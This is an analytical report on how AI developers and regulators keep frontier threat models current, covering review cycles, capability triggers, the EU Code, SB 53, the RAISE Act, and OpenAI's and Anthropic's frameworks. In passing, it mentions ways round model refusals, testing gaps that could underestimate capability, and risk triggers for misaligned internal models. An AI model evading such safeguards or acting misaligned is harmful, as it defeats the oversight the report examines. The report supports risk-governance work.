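# Horizon scanning and review cycles for keeping AI threat models current

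## What a threat model contains and how it goes out of date

A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with what help from an AI system and against which defences. Threat modelling comes from computer security and national security, and companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models now use it to decide which dangerous abilities to test for. By December 2025, twelve of these companies had published a frontier safety framework, a document describing how the company identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. If a threat model describes a situation that no longer exists, tests based on it measure the wrong thing, and safeguards triggered by the results may come too late.

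Developers, legislators and researchers have tried several ways to keep threat models current, including fixed review dates, rules that require a review when a model reaches a certain ability, searches for new tools, expert panels and trials with human participants. These methods differ in how quickly they detect changes and in what they miss. Frequent revision also has drawbacks.

### From threat model to test

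*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a voluntary draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, advises developers to write down four things for each threat before they train a model: the actor who might misuse it, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how relevant the model's abilities are to each task, and the harm itself. To estimate the risk, developers must also consider the actor's motives, the tools the actor already has, and barriers such as limited access to physical materials. A full threat model therefore has six parts: actor, goal, steps, help from AI, defences and harm. Several of these concern the world outside the model. The Institute points out that AI may help with only some of the tasks in a chain, and that controls on physical materials may affect the risk more than anything the model can do.

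Analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or start with an AI model's abilities and ask what they might lead to. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reported in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that its members use both approaches. Either one should produce a scenario that names the tasks involved, the abilities an actor would exploit and the other tools the actor would need.

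Developers use the scenario to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of all twelve frameworks by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Google DeepMind's description of its method. The company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to follow them. OpenAI also maintains a threat model for each category of risk it tracks and uses it to set thresholds. Testers then check whether a model has reached the threshold. Because the real task is often too dangerous to attempt, they use substitutes: a harmless task of similar difficulty, one critical step, or questions that draw on the same knowledge.

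An invented example shows how much a threat model depends on its assumptions. In January a developer considers a novice, someone with a basic scientific education and no laboratory experience, who wants to produce a known biological agent and asks a chat assistant for help. The developer sets the threshold at the point where the assistant would significantly help such a person past the steps that normally stop them. The developer plans two tests. The first is a set of written questions about solving laboratory problems. The second is a study of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with a stated set of other tools. This study compares novices who have the assistant with novices who have only a search engine. Because it is expensive, the developer will run it only if the assistant scores above 60 per cent on the written questions. In January the assistant scores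 35 per cent.

| Part | Assumption in January | What could make it false | Signal that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | A novice works alone | Trained scientists or organised groups begin to seek the same help | Expert-level requests in usage monitoring; warnings from government agencies |
| Goal | The novice wants to copy a known agent | A new biological design tool brings altered agents within reach | A scan of newly released tools and papers |
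| Steps | Practical laboratory work stops most novices | A commercial service or simpler equipment removes the obstacle | New products on the market; trials in which novices succeed |
| Help from AI | The assistant answers written questions only | A stronger model, or the same model with image input or other software | A jump in test scores; a new product feature |
| Defences | The assistant refuses harmful requests and suppliers screen orders | A way round the refusals spreads; suppliers screen less | Findings from people hired to attack the safeguards; audits of suppliers |
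| Harm | Existing treatments would contain an outbreak | A treatment runs short or stops working | Public health reports |

Only the fourth row is mainly about the assistant. A developer that watches its own models closely could still miss a change in any of the other five.

### Why clean results can mislead

A threat model can also be wrong from the start. If novices could already manage the laboratory work in January and the developer had never checked, the mistake dates from the first draft and calls for better scrutiny at that stage. An out-of-date threat model, by contrast, has at least one assumption that was reasonable when it was made but has since become false. More care in January would not have prevented this, so someone has to keep checking whether the assumptions still hold.

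Telling the two apart afterwards requires a dated record of what the threat modellers believed and why. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argued that a risk register, an organisation's list of identified risks, should include the assumptions behind each entry and a history of changes. Some cyber risk models already include assumptions in this form.

A mistake in the original threat model has a fair chance of being found early, when outside experts read it and the first tests produce odd results. A later change happens after people have come to trust the tests. Suppose that in June the developer in the example lets the assistant read photographs. A novice can now show it a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. The written test questions contain no photographs, so the score rises only from 35 to 38. The uplift study might have revealed the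 difference, but the developer runs it only if the score exceeds 60. If suppliers stop screening orders, the score does not change. In both cases the developer sees a score below 60 and has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Capability thresholds serve as a proxy for risk, but Ziosi and colleagues observed that they often leave out the threat landscape, meaning the actors, tools and defences around the model. Running the same test more often does little to fix this. Microsoft, for instance, has committed to re-testing its models at least every six months to catch gains from later training and added tools. Re-testing can show that a model has become more capable, but it can't show that the test relies on an outdated picture of the attacker unless somebody also reopens the threat model.

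### Scans, cycles and triggers

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that could matter later. In the example, a scan might find the new design tool while it was still a research paper. A review cycle is a fixed interval after which someone must re-examine a threat model or framework. A trigger is an event or measured change that requires a review whenever it occurs. The coding company Magic set an unusually concrete trigger. Once a model exceeds 50 per cent on a named programming benchmark, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before substantial further development or public release.

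All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, but the passages it quotes vary in firmness. Five specify an interval. Microsoft promises an explicit discussion every six months of how its framework may need to improve; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise a review or update at least once a year; and G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, promises an annual external review. Google DeepMind adds a trigger, reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy has been materially undermined. Meta expects to update its framework "in the future", and Naver, a South Korean internet company, says it will do so continuously, without giving an interval. Even a fixed interval only obliges a company to review its framework, and the frameworks usually don't specify how deeply it must re-examine the underlying threat models.

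Commitments to scan for unfamiliar risks are rarer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 per cent. On processes for identifying previously unknown risks, nine companies scored zero and the other three no more than 10. No company committed to updating its risk models with findings from red teams, the people it assigns to attack its systems under supervision. Meta did better on looking for new risks after release, with periodic threat-modelling workshops, though it did not specify how often it would hold them. These scores cover only published commitments, and a company may well scan without having promised to.

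### How long a change goes unnoticed

Four delays separate a change in the world from a test that takes account of it. Someone has to notice the change, the organisation has to decide that it matters, analysts have to revise the threat model, and testers have to rebuild the tests.

A review cycle mainly affects the first delay. If reviews take place every T months and changes arrive evenly over time, a change waits T/2 months on average for the next review, and almost T months if it arrives just after one. With yearly reviews, changes are therefore noticed six months late on average and twelve months late at worst. Reviewing every six months halves both figures.

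This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that each review catches everything. If a review catches a given change with probability p, independently each time, the average delay becomes T/2 + T(1 − p)/p. For yearly reviews that each catch half of the changes, the average is 18 months. Triggers shorten the delay. If they catch a share q of changes at once, and reviews catch the rest, the average falls to (1 − q)T/2. A yearly cycle whose triggers catch half of all changes is therefore as fast on average as a six-monthly cycle without triggers. However, the delay can still reach twelve months for changes that nobody thought to write a trigger for.

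OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and began a limited release of GPT-5.6 two months later, as 9to5Mac reported in *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. The next launch followed on 3 September, again to selected customers first, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Constellation Research, 2026). OpenAI therefore averaged about 2.2 months between releases over those 133 days. At this pace, a 12-month cycle spans five or six major releases, and the average six-month delay spans nearly three. Anthropic's Claude Mythos line moved more slowly, from a preview on 7 April through Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, averaging about three and a half months between releases.

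The release of a new AI model is only a rough sign that a threat model needs to change. Some releases leave every assumption in the threat model intact, and a new laboratory service can undermine an assumption without any release. But some releases matter a great deal. Constellation Research described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model with critical cybersecurity capability. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR surveyed, "critical" describes capabilities that carry a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. A cyber threat model that passed its yearly review in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 came out, would not have been due for another until April 2027.

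Shorter review cycles reduce the delay in noticing a change, but not the delays in deciding, revising and rebuilding the tests. Suppose those three steps take one, two and three months. With yearly reviews, noticing takes 6 months on average, so the total is 12 months. Quarterly reviews cut noticing to 1.5 months, but the total falls only to 7.5. Rebuilding can easily take longer than three months if the new test involves people working in a laboratory, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute called the most comprehensive and resource-intensive kind of uplift study.

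### What frequent revision costs

The first drawback is that results become harder to compare. If the developer in the example replaces its written questions with a set that includes photographs, and the next model scores 55, nobody can say how much of the rise from 38 is due to the model rather than the test. Ziosi and colleagues noted that small differences in prompts and set-up can shift results even without a deliberate revision. The developer can run older models through the new test to restate their results, at extra expense.

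The baseline, the set of existing tools against which a developer measures added risk, can also go out of date. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help to novices, for example, uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A fixed baseline keeps assessments on one scale, but it doesn't reflect changes in the surrounding threats. Updating the baseline at each revision keeps it realistic but invites what the Frontier Model Forum called "risk creep", in which each new model passes because it adds only a little to what is already available, while the total risk grows.

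Every revision also gives a company an opportunity to loosen its commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of Google DeepMind's and xAI's frameworks. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind stated that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe, "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. This change weakened a promise to keep the company's threat models current. The same revision replaced a numerical benchmark for AI that speeds up AI research, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, with "historical rates". xAI's final framework of August 2025 omitted specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

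Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that some such changes may reflect honest learning, since a company can discover that it set an early threshold badly. But they complained that outsiders cannot tell whether a company is learning or weakening its commitments when it publishes neither a log of its changes nor its reasons for them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but it published extensive reasons, which critics could then dispute.

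## Scheduled reviews in the EU code of practice and California law

Until 2025, companies chose their own review dates. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) now sets review dates for developers of the most capable models, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, does the same for large developers. Both require a company to give reasons when it changes its framework, which partly addresses Stelling and colleagues' complaint about unexplained revisions. Neither sets a separate date for reviewing the threat models behind the framework.

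### Two clocks under the EU code

Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The duties concern "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. A signatory has to keep two documents current. Its framework sets out how it manages risk across all its models, and its Model Report justifies the company's view that a particular model's risks are acceptable. Both go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

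A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it places the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework or the company's adherence to it. The Code's examples include a planned change in how the company develops models, a safeguard that is becoming less effective, and a serious incident or near miss. An incident involving another company's model also counts if the two models are similar.

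The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company checks whether its processes suit the risks of its models, given how it develops and releases them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists any departures from the framework, explains them and plans remedies. If the company then updates the framework, it must add a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. It gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

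The second clock runs faster. For its most capable models on the market, a company must send the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. It may skip the update in three cases: the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report; the company will release a more capable model in less than a month; or it can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model for every risk it has identified. (Propensities are a model's behavioural tendencies. Affordances are what its set-up allows it to do, for example through access to tools.)

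This six-monthly update covers the threat model because the company must base it on a full risk assessment. The company identifies the risks, develops scenarios for each, and gathers information from sources other than the AI model, such as literature reviews, market analyses, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. It then models the risks, estimates their probability and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. It need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This avoids unnecessary work, but an old assumption can pass from one report to the next if nobody checks whether it still holds.

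The first exception leaves a larger gap because it depends only on the model. Suppose that in the January example suppliers stop screening orders, but the assistant's capabilities, propensities and affordances stay the same. The six-monthly duty would then not apply, even though one of the developer's assumptions had become false.

The six-month review deadline may matter little for companies that release models quickly, because each new model needs its own full assessment before it goes on the market. OpenAI has recently averaged about 2.2 months between releases, which could mean two or three assessments every six months.

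### Early updates and lighter tests

Between scheduled reports, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer stands up. The European Commission's Code gives five examples:

- a condition that the company itself listed in advance has come about;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for example through further training or new tools;
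- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one;
- outside developments have undermined the tests' relevance to the real world, improved the state of the art in testing, or otherwise suggested that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The first item refers to the list, required in every Model Report, of reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would fail. The developer in the example could have listed "the assistant accepts photographs" and "suppliers stop screening orders". This is the closest the Code comes to requiring a company to write down its assumptions and monitor them.

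The deadline for an early update depends on the cause. When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. The developer who let the assistant read photographs in June would probably have had to reassess it before releasing that change, even though the score on the written questions had barely moved. When the cause is anything else, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem.

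Developers have a harder time becoming aware of changes that happen elsewhere. After release, the Code mainly requires them to monitor the model and its effects, through user feedback, incident reports, public forums and access for outside evaluators. The broader search for outside information is part of the full assessment. Between assessments, developers might therefore learn that suppliers had stopped screening only if they had listed that condition and assigned someone to check it.

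Companies must also run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout a model's life. A trigger point may be a date, an amount of training computation, a stage of development, a wider group of users or a new affordance. The company chooses the points and must justify them in its framework. If the results are worrying, it can deepen the assessment or start a full one. These tests can catch unexpected improvements in a model, but like Microsoft's six-monthly re-testing, they can repeat questions based on an outdated picture of the attacker.

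### Who carries out the review

The Code also requires companies to assign responsibility for this work. A company meets the requirement if a board committee oversees risk management, the executives who run research and products are responsible for managing the risks, a separate executive monitors the process and conducts risk assessments, and an audit function checks the process for the board. The monitoring executive, for example a chief risk officer, must not also run research or product development. An executive who did both would have a reason to judge last year's threat model still adequate so that a product could launch.

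Few companies had described a dedicated executive risk officer in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve companies a median score of zero on this measure, and only Anthropic, which scored 75 per cent, documented a similar position in detail. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October, identified the division of responsibilities as the part of this commitment most in need of clarification and gave companies a detailed checklist for dividing them.

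### Yearly reviews in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires "large frontier developers" to publish a framework and "review and, as appropriate, update" it at least once a year, according to the text reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation. The term covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computational operations. A company that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

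The public sees more of the California process than of the EU one, in which companies publish only summaries, and only where managing the risks requires it. But SB 53's 30-day deadline applies only after a "material modification", which the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company itself first judges whether a change counts. If a review ends without a material change, SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish anything about it.

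The framework must also describe how the company revisits and updates it, including "any criteria that trigger updates". A company with no such criteria can apparently comply by describing only a yearly review. The Code, by contrast, gives examples of events that call for an early review.

Penalties in California can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The listed violations include failing to publish a required document and failing to comply with one's own framework, but not missing a yearly review as such. A company that writes the review into its framework makes the duty easier to enforce, although Stelling and colleagues noted that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

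SB 53 adds a faster schedule for models that a large developer uses internally. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The schedule doesn't require a new assessment each quarter.

New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same yearly review and 30-day rule but differs in some details. Companies must describe their practices "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative to the three-monthly schedule. Large developers must also renew a disclosure statement every two years, but this covers ownership and contact details, not threats. The new office's power to write further rules could matter more, because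 the office could require companies to send it their frameworks.

### Keeping the rules themselves current

SB 53 uses training computation and revenue to identify the companies that matter, but these criteria may become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must assess recent developments and recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which decides whether to act.

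This yearly review does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is itself a small threat model. The definition requires a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and that happens in one of a few specified ways. The heading for cyberattacks, for instance, covers only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks in which a criminal group closely directs an AI system. Even if the Department finds that such attacks have become the greater danger, its duty to make recommendations covers only the definitions of models and developers. New York's office has a broader duty, because from 2028 its yearly report must include any updates it recommends to the act as a whole.

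The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter similarly recommended reviewing the Code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They thought regular reviews would make the rules more predictable for companies. They also warned that the AI Act's computation threshold, 10^25 operations, had covered a handful of models when the Act passed but might cover hundreds within a few years.

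The chairs also worried that the AI Office's staff faced so many urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for their work. They proposed a dedicated foresight unit. Companies can have the same problem if many compulsory reports take up the time of staff who would otherwise look for new threats.

### What regulators could enforce by December 2026

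The AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU duties on 2 August 2026 and made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

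On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told journalists that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously linked a possible recall to specific incidents in public. The warning concerned control of advanced models, so it gives little indication of how the AI Office would treat a late or superficial review.

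California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), so the first yearly review is due by 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for the Department of Technology's first recommendations. The law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

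### How OpenAI turned the rules into a procedure

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including SB 53 and the Code. A separate Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to severe risks, which may go further than the law requires.

Seven offices or groups may propose a change to OpenAI's governance framework: the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI then publishes the changes and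 its reasons for them in a changelog within 30 days.

OpenAI also promises a full assessment of the framework at least every 12 months. It names five kinds of factor that its lawyers may consider:

- changes in law or regulatory guidance;
- changes in the capabilities of frontier models and related technologies;
- new approaches to safeguards;
- incidents elsewhere in the industry;
- new best practices and standards.

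Of the six parts of a threat model, this list clearly covers help from AI and defences. It doesn't mention the actor, the goal, the steps or the harm, although an incident or a change in technology might lead a reviewer to consider them. The framework makes assumptions about these parts. For example, OpenAI treats access to fissile material and specialised equipment as a significant barrier to building a nuclear weapon. This is reasonable, and OpenAI says it will keep developing its nuclear threat models with national security experts, but the list doesn't include a yearly check of each barrier.

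For individual models, OpenAI's wording departs from the Code in several places.

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | The company sends an updated report unless an exception applies | The company determines whether to update the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
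| Exception for a coming release | The company will release a more capable model in less than a month | The company plans to release one in less than a month |
| Lighter tests | The company runs them at trigger points that it has justified | The company "may from time to time" run them |
| Start of the 12-month clock | Release of the model | Effective dates of SB 53 and the Code |

The word "materially" matters most, because it would let OpenAI skip the six-monthly update if it gave a model a new tool and judged that the model's capabilities had changed only slightly. Under the Code, OpenAI could not use that exception, because the new tool would have changed the model's affordances. OpenAI does promise an earlier update if new uses or integrations materially increase risk, which narrows the difference. The published document is only a summary of the framework that OpenAI maintains for the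 EU, and the full version may follow the Code more closely.

OpenAI repeats the third exception, which covers similarly safe or safer models, almost unchanged. It also promises to document the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for a model might fail. Regularly comparing that record with events could do more than the yearly assessment to keep OpenAI's threat models current.

### How new risks enter the risk models

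After a new risk is found, analysts still have to work out how it could lead to harm, and testers have to decide what to measure. The comparison by Stelling and colleagues suggests that company frameworks are weak at this stage. Its 65 criteria are adapted from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Stelling and colleagues give supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

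Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. On identifying risks, such a company would score 47 per cent, against a median of 16.

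Most frameworks started from a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Even Meta, which promised threat-modelling workshops, set no interval for them, so outsiders could not say that one was overdue. Without a commitment to update their risk models with red-team findings, developers could treat a danger that testers discovered as specific to the AI model tested.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. They also thought low scores might be natural in such a young field. Even so, outsiders have little besides a company's written commitments to judge whether it will follow up a new risk.

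A framework can include a risk while the risk model is still at an early stage, as OpenAI's governance framework does with harmful manipulation. It lists manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, alongside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has set no capability tiers for it. It argues, perhaps rightly, that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand.

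### The case for fixed dates

A fixed date leaves little to interpretation, because the regulator can see whether a report due every six months has arrived. Most triggers in these texts instead depend on phrases such as "reasonable grounds" and "materially undermined", and the company that would have to do the work also decides whether they apply. Stelling and colleagues found similar language throughout the voluntary frameworks, where phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments.

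Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, while the chairs of the drafting groups had wanted an AI safety unit of 100. A team of 36 can easily track which reports are late, but investigating whether each company should have noticed a change in the world would take far more work.

A review is harder to skip when the company must document it. The EU's six-monthly report is the hardest to skip, because the company must either send a document or rely on one of three named exceptions. The EU's yearly framework assessment is slightly easier to skip. The company doesn't automatically send it to the AI Office, but must keep track of its key decisions and produce evidence on request. In California, a company could skip a yearly review and outsiders couldn't tell, because it would look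 the same as a review that changed nothing. The person most likely to expose the skipped review would be an employee who works on these risks, and SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation for reporting a violation.

The main objection is that a company can meet every deadline without re-examining any of its assumptions. Suppose the developer in the example uses OpenAI's five factors for its first yearly review. The reviewers find one new regulation, no relevant incident, and a score of 38 on the written questions, well below the threshold of 60. They update a reference, write an accurate changelog and submit it on time. Nobody has called a supplier, so the threat model still contains the assumption that suppliers screen orders. In the earlier estimate of delay, the law fixes the time between reviews, but the company still determines how likely each review is to catch a change.

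Routine reviews give people an occasion to raise doubts, and changelogs give critics a record to examine. Both help more with changes a company makes than with assumptions it leaves alone, because a changelog doesn't record questions that nobody raised. Fixed deadlines are also slow when events move quickly. An incident, rather than a scheduled review, led OpenAI to revise its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

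The Code already contains most of what a more demanding review would need. Each Model Report lists the conditions under which its justification would fail. At every review, the company could record who checked each condition, what evidence they used and when they found it. The required framework assessment, which covers adequacy and adherence, doesn't call for such a record, but the AI Office could ask for one. Even a small team could then quickly see which entries were missing.

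## Capability triggers and periodic risk reports at Anthropic

Anthropic has used both fixed dates and capability triggers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023, has gone through nine versions, and its timing rules now depend more on judgement. Early versions required the company to test its models after a measured amount of progress or a set number of months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead requires Anthropic to report on its main catastrophic risks every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis sooner if it judges that a new model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

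Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and still appeared to be current in November. When Zinner (2026) checked Anthropic's policy page on 12 November for *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the latest dated entry was a risk report from August.

| Version | Effective date | Timing of assessments | Main changes to thresholds and threat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | At set jumps in effective compute and every three months | First version |
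| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | At a fourfold jump in effective compute or after six months of later improvements | Adds a threshold for AI research; autonomous replication no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No change | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No change | Excludes more kinds of insider from a security standard |
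| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months, plus off-cycle updates | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No change | Clarifies the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No change | None; strengthens oversight of external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Refines the rule on off-cycle updates | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
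| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Revises the threshold for automated research again |

### Effective compute and the fourfold trigger

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer trains this year's model with three times as much computation as last year's, using methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Anthropic uses these numbers in a footnote to illustrate an ordinary pace of progress.

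Unlike a calendar, a trigger based on effective compute adjusts to the speed of progress without anyone rewriting the rule. If effective compute grows g-fold each year, a k-fold increase takes ln k / ln g years. At ninefold annual growth, a developer reaches a fourfold trigger every ln 4 / ln 9 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. If the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much growth as two did before, annual growth becomes 9 × 9 = 81-fold and the developer reaches the trigger every 3.8 months.

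Under the 2023 policy, the three-month limit would usually have been reached before effective compute grew fourfold. If growth is smooth, effective compute quadruples in less than three months only when it grows more than 256-fold a year. With the six-month limit that Anthropic adopted in 2024, that threshold falls to 16-fold a year. The compute trigger was most useful for unusually large training runs, which can increase effective compute fourfold well before the time limit.

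The 2023 policy also called for a safety margin, with tests giving warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous threshold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold increase takes 9.8 months, so a test three months later would still come almost seven months before the model reached the threshold. At 81-fold annual growth, the increase takes 4.9 months, and the same test would come about two months before. But Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

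### Three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay let its teams improve their elicitation (getting a model to perform at its best). The company then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". In the changelog, it added that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of more comprehensive tests and better methods.

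Doubling the interval is a large response to a breach as small as a three-day delay. It also doubles the average wait for the next round of tests, from 1.5 months to 3. Whether Anthropic gained anything depends on how much more the slower tests find. If each round of rushed quarterly tests catches half of the important changes, then by the earlier formula a change goes unnoticed for 4.5 months on average. Six-monthly tests shorten that time only if each round catches more than 80 per cent of them.

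Anthropic's review found that some tests had omitted basic elicitation techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. An attacker who used these techniques could have got more out of the model than Anthropic's testers had. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

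### What a compute trigger misses

Better elicitation or new tools can make a model more dangerous without any new training. The developer in the January example may have used no extra training computation when it let its assistant read photographs. Anthropic's six-month limit partly covered such changes because it applied to "accumulated post-training enhancements", which are improvements made after a model's main training.

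Neither rule accounted for new actors. If trained scientists started asking the assistant for help that only novices had sought before, effective compute would stay the same. A test six months later would probably still measure help to novices unless someone had reconsidered who the attacker was. Under version 2.0, testers had to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, which made the results depend even more on an up-to-date understanding of those adversaries.

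### From measurement to judgement

Version 3 no longer ties assessments to a particular jump in effective compute. It requires a Risk Report, covering Anthropic's models and safeguards together, every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an off-cycle update, an analysis of an individual model's risks, in two situations:

- it publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public;
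- it determines that a model in use inside the company could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of every model it has already analysed in public.

A misaligned model acts on aims its developers did not intend. For an internal model, Anthropic has 30 days to publish, counted from the company's determination and not from the day its staff start using the model. If the company is slow or reluctant to assess the model, the deadline is also delayed. This rule doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons, presumably because outsiders have no access to an internal model unless someone steals it.

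Anthropic had been moving away from numerical rules for some time. In 2024 it stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required an argument that each model was far enough from the thresholds, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. In February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it said it was "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a model had reached one of the thresholds for AI research, and that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like".

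Relying on judgement lets staff respond to a jump in ability from any source, including better elicitation or a new tool. They also don't have to run a full set of tests just because a model has passed a numerical threshold that means little. However, nobody outside Anthropic can calculate when one model becomes "significantly" more capable than another, whereas outsiders could in principle have estimated when a fourfold jump was due.

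In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, noted that an internal Anthropic model called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on an aggregate index of capabilities, a gap he equated with about a month of progress. On a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. A company could reasonably call the improvement minor based on the index, but the researcher test matters more for assessing the threat of automated research.

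Small steps can also add up to a large one. Four successive models, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the last, produce a fivefold increase, which would have met the old trigger. Under version 3, each model's system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a release, can count as the previous public analysis. The point of comparison therefore moves forward with every release, and no single step need be significant. The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because they are due however small the steps have been.

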